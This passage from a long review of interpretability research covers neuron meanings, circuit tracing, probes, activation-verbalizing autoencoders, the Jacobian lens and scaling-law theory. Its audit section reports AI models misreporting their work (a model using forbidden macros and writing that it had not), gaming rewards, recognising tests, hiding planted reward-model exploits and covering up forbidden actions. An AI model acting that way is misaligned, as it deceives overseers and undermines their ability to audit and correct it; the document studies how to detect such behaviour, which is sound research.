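- They switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
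- They wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are better than asking whether a description sounds right, because a wrong description would fail them. But the first is fairly easy. If the description is "Colorado", random text will seldom mention anything similar. A harder test, by the standard Gao proposed for autoencoder features, would use passages about Utah or the Rocky Mountains to see whether the description is too broad or too narrow. The second test is more demanding because it requires the strength of the activation on each token.

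Their paper includes a real neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a second function involving tornadoes. Whether these meanings count as unrelated depends on how strictly one judges, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". Tigges and colleagues avoid part of this problem by grouping a neuron's activations into "modes", according to which other neurons cause them and which use the result. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the others, but the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

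Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model with public weights, fires on both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have almost nothing in common, but the neuron helps the model write "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. Some neurons that looked polysemantic may therefore have had one job that researchers missed because they studied only the inputs.

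Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a percentage of cases, so it can't be converted into a percentage of neurons with one meaning. It also depends on the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise can corrupt the averages the J-lens relies on, and they have built a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. However, Shone and Dunlap also tested their conclusions by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

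Neurons have the same practical problem as autoencoders. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. But neurons need no labels or second network, and they changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

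### How many neurons a model needs at once

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether it holds more widely, using 23 models with public weights and between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found how many neurons they had to keep on each token so that the loss rose by no more than 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, which means that every token passes through all the neurons. They belonged to four families:

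| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Someone who took ten seconds to read each neuron's description would need about 39 hours for one token in the smallest model and 33 days of continuous reading in the largest.

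This does not contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, because inneratom-ai counted neurons without interpreting them. The researchers plan a separate study to test the 90% figure. They also set a demanding goal for their count, which was to preserve nearly all of the model's ability to predict text. Explaining why the model gave one particular answer may require far fewer neurons. Still, the results are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to understand a large model just by reading its parts, unless the neurons form larger groups that people can describe as a whole.

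inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's own figure depends on which neurons one includes. Besides the experts chosen for each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. The model is sparse by any of these counts, though less so than the headline suggests.

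How a mixture-of-experts model sorts tokens may also make its neurons look more selective than they are. If one expert receives mostly computer code, its neurons will respond only to code, partly because they rarely receive anything else. inneratom-ai used a simple clustering method to sort tokens into similar groups in two other mixture-of-experts models, and neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. The researchers have not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may not apply there.

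### Where superposition may still occur

Even if most neurons are readable, superposition may occur elsewhere in a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which are in the part of each layer called the MLP. The residual stream needs much more compression because it must carry the results of many layers in one list of numbers. Superposition throughout the model would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved.

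This is an argument about efficiency, not a measurement, but it would explain how both sides could have good evidence. Researchers often train autoencoders on the residual stream, and DeepMind's linear probes also take it as input. Evidence that neurons have clear meanings does not show that the numbers in the stream do. Cammarata's case therefore supports studying neurons directly more strongly than it supports abandoning the idea of superposition.

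### Replies and interests

Several researchers think Cammarata's essay promises too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture of interpretability much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. These replies came in October, before the technical paper and the tests by other groups, so they do not address that later evidence.

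Goodfire has a financial interest in the answer, because its technology is meant to show why AI models behave as they do and is worth more if networks are readable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion. During those talks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Shone and Dunlap are not fully independent either, because both list Anthropic, one of Goodfire's backers, as their affiliation.

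The results may still be right, and outsiders can check many of them because the language models have public weights. inneratom-ai has already checked one figure. The 90% estimate most needs an outside check, because it depends on judgments about meaning that Goodfire's own researchers made.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A person can know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of how they work together. Even in the two-neuron network that detects when exactly one input is on, the labels "counts the inputs" and "both are on" do not explain the network's answer without the formula that combines them. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter in large models.

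## Can researchers trace how a network reaches an answer and find its faults?

Researchers can trace parts of how a large language model reaches an answer. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's internal computations. Anthropic's researchers have used it to find real faults in models before releasing them. But detailed tracing succeeds for only a minority of prompts, and the newest tools sometimes describe things that aren't there.

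### Changing one part and predicting the result

To find out what a neuron does, researchers change its activation, predict how the output should change, and run the network to check the prediction. They need this test because knowing when a neuron is active does not show how it affects the output.

The two-neuron network that detects when exactly one input is on has the output y = h₁ − 2·h₂, where h₂ is active only when both inputs are on. If h₂ cancels the count in that case, forcing it to zero should raise the output from 0 to 2 when both inputs are on, and change nothing otherwise. Both predictions follow from the formula. A third neuron, h₃, with the same incoming weights as h₂ but an outgoing weight of zero, would be active on exactly the same inputs, so anyone who only watched the neurons would describe the two identically. But forcing h₃ to zero would never change the output, because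 the network doesn't use it.

In a language model, researchers may set an activation to zero, replace it with its value on a different input, or add a pattern to it, as in the experiments with injected thoughts. These experiments can mislead too. When researchers remove one part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, so the removed part appears to do nothing even though it normally matters. A change can also push activations into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the output may then change only because the experiment damaged the network. Researchers therefore often compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

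### A rhyme chosen in advance

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation. In 2025 Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced one that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit".

Because the model writes one token at a time, it might have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the last word. To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others on the way to a particular output. They first built a substitute for the model that replaced its neurons with readable features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They then estimated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and removed the connections that contributed little.

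The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. If these features were a plan, changing them should change how the second line ended. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". These experiments are stronger evidence than the graph because they changed the real model, while the graph describes the substitute.

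The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in those cases, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours.

### Why a stated threat makes a model choose the wrong answer

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed investigation of a fault in how the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers questions. The researchers gave the model 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The model gave wrong answers without refusing or warning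 the user.

The researchers considered three explanations. The threat might change which answer the model represents as true. The model might select the right answer, then reverse its choice late in its processing. Or something might prevent it from selecting the right answer in the first place.

To test the first, they used a feature that is normally active on correct answers. The feature was weaker when the threat was present, but in 93% of cases it was still stronger on the correct answer than on the wrong one. So the model usually still contained the information it needed.

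The other two explanations make different predictions about *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head compares a list of numbers from the current position, the query q, with a list from each earlier token, the key k. It then divides its attention according to the resulting scores:

sᵢ = q · kᵢ, attention to token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

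Some attention heads normally attend to the correct answer and carry it forward. If the model reversed its choice after this step, these heads would still attend to the correct answer when the user made a threat. They often attended to the wrong one instead, which rules out a late reversal as the main cause.

A feature that the researchers named "refuse and redirect" interfered. In ordinary conversations, it is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. In the heads that select answers, it combines with features that detect harm and lowers the attention score of text that seems harmful. This can make a head give more attention to the wrong answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correct answer normally scores 2 and the wrong one 0, so a head gives the correct answer 88% of its attention. If the threat lowers the correct answer's score by 2.5 and the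 wrong one's by 0.3, the correct answer gets only 45%.

The researchers then suppressed this feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. Suppressing a refusal feature everywhere might make a model more helpful for many reasons, but the narrower experiment supports the specific claim about attention. In a typical head, the interaction between the refusal feature and the harm features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features, while the refusal feature barely interacted with the features for correct answers.

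The reverse test gave mixed results. Making the wrong answer look more harmful to the model raised accuracy to 81%, as the explanation predicts, but making the correct answer look less harmful did not reliably help. The model may combine signs of harm from many layers, so weakening one feature would leave the others in place. The features the researchers extracted also did not account for all of the activations, and the unexplained part interacted with the refusal feature.

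The model's score of 48.1% fits better with a mechanism that disrupts its choice of answer than with one that reverses it, since a model that reliably chose the wrong answer would have scored close to zero. The score doesn't rule out that the model deliberately deceived dangerous users on some questions. The version of the model without later training as an assistant got every question right even with the threat, so that training either created the mechanism or brought an existing one into use. Goel and colleagues, who present the work as preliminary, found signs of the same mechanism when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice.

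### Reading activations with probes

The harm-pressure study took a great deal of work on one narrow behavior. An auditor with thousands of transcripts needs faster ways to find out what a model's activations contain. The simplest is a linear probe, the kind of classifier that beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's test. It is often a logistic regression trained on labeled activations, such as those from honest and dishonest answers:

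p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are the learned weights and bias, and p is the estimated probability that the label applies. Once trained, a probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the list, so a company could run it on all of a model's output.

However, a probe finds only the features that researchers have labeled, and it can detect information that the network never uses. In the example above, a probe could read "both inputs are on" perfectly from h₃, although h₃ has no effect on the output. Researchers need a causal experiment to determine whether the network relies on what a probe detects.

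### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder needs no labels. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to reduce the average error:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the rebuilt activation. They report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carried much of the information about the activations but not all of it.

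This loss does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score improved. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model reading a passage would be thinking about, and first trained the verbalizer on the resulting summaries. After training, they checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only a little, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. But because the verbalizer was first trained to imitate plausible guesses about a model's thoughts, a description's plausibility is not evidence that it is correct.

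A better test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were incoherent.

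Many of the details in the descriptions are false. On a passage about Korean royal records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. But the researchers could check only claims about the model's input text, so the error rate for claims about its reasoning, which auditors care about more, is unknown.

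The method also requires a lot of computation. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations without training a second model. Their Jacobian lens, the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used, relies on derivatives, as saliency maps do, but it measures how the final layer responds to an activation partway through the network. It averages these derivatives over 1,000 prompts, and over the current and later tokens in each:

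J = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h ]

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the table the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging across prompts is important because a derivative from one prompt also reflects how the model uses the activation in that prompt.

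In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "soccer". The researchers replaced the activation's soccer component with a rugby component of equal size, without changing the rest, and the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

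The lens can also reveal steps that the model does not write down. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on 3² − 2. Midway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although neither word appeared in the output.

The words in the lens account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers removed the strongest of these words across many layers, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that needed several steps of unwritten reasoning, but it still classified the sentiment of texts as well as before. It also did much better on math problems when it could write out its reasoning. The lens therefore seems to show a small part of the network that matters a lot for unwritten reasoning.

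The method can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and the words it produces for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings.

### What audits found before release

The most convincing result from an audit concerned early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to users who had written in English. In one case, the natural language descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began to write in it, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the replies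 in the original language. They later found such examples, and this evidence does not depend on the descriptions being correct.

In another audit, researchers investigated why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. They gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, in which a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question and later outweighed one for "ends in 92". The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave 491 instead of the calculator's result, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

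The evidence about motives is weaker. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (stored shortcuts for longer code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Reasoning about how to mislead a grader appeared in the descriptions but not in anything the model wrote, so the descriptions are the only evidence of its motive.

To test whether descriptions can capture this sort of motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say "penalty" instead of "reward", odd answers became more common, and a random change had a smaller effect. This edit is more informative than the one with the mouse because it did not contain the answer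 it was meant to produce. But the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

Auditors also want to know whether a model can tell that it is being tested, since it might behave differently in real use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehavior rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. The original score had partly measured the model's ability to recognize tests, although it is hard to be sure that such a change affects nothing else in the model.

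Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and counted the response as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 descriptions indicated it. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged two of 50 sampled real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

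The researchers could not directly check how the model represented its situation, so they tested the measure by making changes that should affect that representation. For example, they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, and added or subtracted the internal pattern associated with being tested. The measure generally changed as they predicted, though some differences from rewriting were small enough to be due to chance.

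The percentages mean little, because they depend on the number of tokens sampled. If 1% of the tokens in a response would produce a description that mentions a test, a sample of 50 tokens includes at least one of them about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and a sample of 200 about 87%. On a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions revealed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own writing did, apparently because the sample missed the few tokens where the model mentioned it.

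Researchers can also plant a fault and see whether an auditor finds it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit 47 supposed biases of the system that scored its answers, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents worked out the underlying cause of its behavior without access to the training data when they could talk to the model and read its activations through a natural language autoencoder, which describes them in words. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, agents with the descriptions did not find significantly more of the individual biases, and the underlying cause never appeared in descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer, so an auditor who chose that layer could have missed it.

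Gurnee and colleagues report similar findings with the Jacobian lens. In the same kind of deliberately altered model, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During tests of normal models, it sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those words from the activations could bring out harmful behavior that the models had not otherwise displayed.

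### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

All these methods produce words or diagrams that people find meaningful, but people can also find meaning in noise. The warning about random networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, applies to probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses.

The kind of statistical test they recommend could work as follows. Suppose a search finds a small circuit that reproduces 85% of a trained network's answers. The researchers could run the same search on 19 networks with random weights. If k of them score at least as well, the chance of the trained network ranking so high by luck is

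p = (k + 1) / (19 + 1)

If none of the 19 reaches 85%, p is 0.05, and the circuit probably reflects something the network learned. If six reach it, p is 0.35, and the score of 85% is very weak evidence of that.

An explanation that beats random networks may still not be the right one, because several explanations may fit equally well. For example, the two-neuron network can be explained as a corrected count or as "either" minus "both". These explanations predict the same output for every input and every change to h₁ or h₂, so no experiment on those neurons can decide between them. Méloux and colleagues think such problems help explain why interpretability findings often fail to generalize.

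Some recent work already includes part of what they ask for. Goel and colleagues compared their feature interactions with random pairs, and Gurnee and colleagues compared removing words with removing random directions. Those controls show that the chosen parts of a trained network differ from random ones, but not how often the whole procedure would produce an equally convincing explanation of an untrained network.

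### Practical results or full understanding?

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their own progress and other people's had disappointed them. Attempts to rewrite activations as lists of features still left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret. Modern systems also work through long chains of reasoning, choose tokens partly at random and act on the results of tools, so an explanation of one token covers very little of what they do. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda, the team's leader, no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

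The team now starts from a practical problem and judges a method by how well it solves it, trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is the test-awareness experiment on Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had worked for years on sparse autoencoders to find better directions for this kind of experiment, but a pattern from one pair of prompts worked at least as well. Nanda and colleagues think their own autoencoder research would have gone faster if they had tried autoencoders on real tasks earlier, instead of improving scores whose meaning was unclear.

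Leo Gao defended full understanding in a reply a few days later. He argued that researchers often can't distinguish between hypotheses from behavior alone, for instance when a model may be hiding its aims. A programmer who prints out a few values learns a little at a time, while one who uses a debugger can see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks an understanding of why networks work is more likely to carry over than a method that happens to work today.

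He and colleagues at OpenAI had also made progress by training small language models in which almost all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had few connections. This let them isolate very small circuits, such as one that closes quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They checked that the circuit could do the task alone and that the model failed without it. This explanation is far more complete than any for the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the task is trivial, and such models cost much more to train than ordinary ones of the same ability. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that the cost will fall far enough to train leading models this way.

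Some readers objected to how the team chooses projects. One commenter on the announcement doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and feared that asking for benefits within ten years would discourage the most important science. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if research on a network's internals has to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that performs best will survive even if it explains nothing. The post criticizes natural language autoencoders on these grounds, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description.

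The two sides are partly answering different questions. An auditor looking for a fault needs only one good lead and an independent way to check it, as the Russian replies showed, so incomplete tools are well suited to the job. Ruling out a hidden fault of some kind requires knowing that the tools would have revealed it, and an auditor can't be sure of that when an autoencoder misses a planted motive at one layer and finds it at another. Results from the past two years therefore support Nanda's team on how to find problems in current models, but they don't answer Gao's argument, because none of the practical methods can yet rule problems out.

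Anthropic's team moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that over the past year the team had shifted from mainly trying to understand networks fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. The decline in written reasoning also made it more urgent to monitor activations directly. These reasons for urgency would hold even if full understanding were possible in the long run. The team will continue some basic research on how models think and how their training generalizes to new situations.

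## Is there a scientific theory of why deep learning works?

Deep learning has no complete scientific theory yet. Researchers can predict some overall results of training, such as how much a language model's average error will fall if it is trained on more data, and they can explain a few of these patterns mathematically. They still cannot fully explain why trained networks do well on examples that were not in their training data.

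Why deep learning works is a separate question from how a trained network computes its answers. Someone could trace every circuit in a network and still not know why training produced that network instead of one that had merely memorized its examples.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Memorizing is well within a network's abilities, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a photograph of a frog might carry the label "truck". A network could fit these labels only by memorizing them. The researchers then trained standard networks on both versions of the data, without any special measures to discourage memorizing:

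| Network | Parameters | True labels, accuracy on new images | Random labels, accuracy in training | Random labels, accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet-style network | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain layered network | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million labels chosen at random from 1,000 categories. Fitting random labels took only somewhat longer than fitting true ones.

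This was a problem for classical learning theory, which explained success on new data by limits on what a family of models can fit. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, works by flipping a coin for each of n training examples to get σᵢ = +1 or −1, then finding the model h in the family that best matches the coins:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A family that can't match coin flips has an R near 0, and one that can match any sequence has an R of 1. Classical guarantees limit the gap between training error and test error to roughly the size of R. For these networks R is about 1, so the guarantee is only that the gap is at most about 100 percentage points, which is true of any model.

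Measures to prevent memorizing didn't explain the results either. Penalizing large weights and training on randomly cropped images raised the small Inception's accuracy to 89.05%, but the network also did well without them. The same network, trained the same way, was right 86% of the time after learning from true labels and 10% after learning from random ones. An explanation therefore has to involve the data as well as the network.

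Zhang and colleagues' paper led to a large research effort, but five years later *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) found that there was still no satisfactory explanation. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) still calls generalization a central puzzle. It reports that networks which memorize the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on new ones. Fitting the training data therefore doesn't determine how a network responds to new inputs, and something else must make training on real data favor networks that respond correctly.

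The best partial explanation is that training finds simple patterns first, and that real data contain many simple patterns that carry over to new examples. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which networks first learned the differences between category averages and only later learned more complicated statistics. Language models first mostly predict common words, then use pairs of words, then triples. When labels are random, there are no such patterns to find, so a network can only memorize the labels. But researchers have defined "simple" precisely only in special cases, and nobody has shown that training in general finds the simplest network that fits the data.

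### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such partial results were beginning to form a theory, which they proposed calling *learning mechanics* by analogy with branches of physics. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and learning mechanics would similarly predict overall quantities, such as a network's loss, without following each weight. The paper gives five lines of evidence: simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, the mathematics of infinitely large networks, simple empirical laws, methods for choosing training settings, and similarities between different models.

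A deep linear network is one of the solvable cases. It has layers but no bends, so its output is only a weighted sum of its inputs. Training it is still complicated, because weights in different layers multiply each other. In the smallest example, the network computes a·b·x and has to learn y = s·x, where s is the strength of a pattern in the data. Take the loss as ½(s − ab)². If a and b start out equal and training takes very small steps, the product u = ab changes at the rate

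du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s, the strength of the pattern. Starting from 0.01, it reaches half its final value at time ln(s/0.01 − 1)/(2s), which is 0.75 for a pattern of strength 4 and 2.3 for one of strength 1. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached only about 4% of its final value. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that larger deep linear networks also learn patterns one after another, strongest first, if they start from suitable weights. Learning strong patterns first may help networks generalize, because strong patterns in data are less likely to be noise than weak ones.

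Mathematicians can also simplify a network by assuming that each layer has infinitely many neurons. In one version of this approach, each weight barely changes during training, but there are so many weights that the output changes substantially. The network then behaves like a model that is linear in its weights, and researchers can accurately predict how well it will do on new data. However, unlike neurons in real networks, its neurons never learn to detect anything new.

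If the output of such a network is shrunk by a larger factor, the weights have to move more, and the neurons learn features. The same contrast appears in small networks. In one experiment, a network with 200 neurons was trained to imitate a network with three. Its weights gathered around the directions used by the three neurons when its output was multiplied by a small number, but hardly moved when the multiplier was large, although the loss still fell.

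This mathematics already has a practical use. Developers find a good step size η mostly by trial and error, which is very expensive for a large model, and under the usual settings the best value shrinks as a network gets wider. The theory gives a rule for rescaling the settings with width, of the form η = η₀ · (width)ᶜ. When Yang and colleagues applied such a rule to language models in 2022, the best η₀ stayed nearly constant across widths, so developers could find it on a small model and use it for a large one. The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and researchers have only partly explained why the rule works so well at ordinary sizes.

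Neural networks built in different ways sometimes appear to learn similar things. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of vision models. Networks that memorized random labels, by contrast, classified new images differently from one another, which fits the idea that structure in real data largely determines what networks learn. But Simon and colleagues note a 2026 finding that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

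### Scaling laws

The most useful empirical laws in deep learning describe how loss falls as developers use larger models and more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because several different words can follow the same text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

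At the time, developers were building ever larger models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. The formula shows why this was wasteful. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Putting two real models into the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
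|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their prediction that a smaller model trained on more data would outperform the existing model Gopher with about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla did so on a large range of tasks, even though it was over four times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula. Researchers still use the formula, for instance in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026).

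But a formula with five fitted constants describes a regularity without explaining it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the exponent for data from two properties of text. The connection between two words weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next word also falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the part that more text can remove shrinks as n^(−γ). The argument then has three steps:

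1. With P training tokens, random noise in the measured connections is about 1/√P, so a model can detect connections only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
2. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining avoidable loss is the uncertainty that earlier text would have removed.
3. Putting that distance into n^(−γ) gives an avoidable loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

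The predicted exponent was 0.185 for a collection of simple children's stories, based on a γ of 0.325 and a β of 0.88, and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Doubling the data should therefore cut the avoidable loss by about 12% for the stories and 9% for Wikipedia. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of models the researchers trained.

This is real progress, because nobody adjusted the exponent to fit the losses. The test is not entirely independent of neural networks, since Cagnetta and colleagues had to use trained models to estimate γ, though several kinds of model gave consistent estimates. The larger uncertainty is whether the result holds for leading models, which train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. The models in these tests could use connections across only a few dozen tokens.

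### The edge of stability

Another empirical law concerns the shape of the loss, pictured as a landscape over all possible weights. The landscape's *sharpness* at a given point is how strongly it curves in the direction where it curves most. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives.) Sharpness matters because a training step that is too long for the curvature overshoots the bottom of a valley.

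In a valley with loss ½kx², the slope is kx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηkx = (1 − ηk)x

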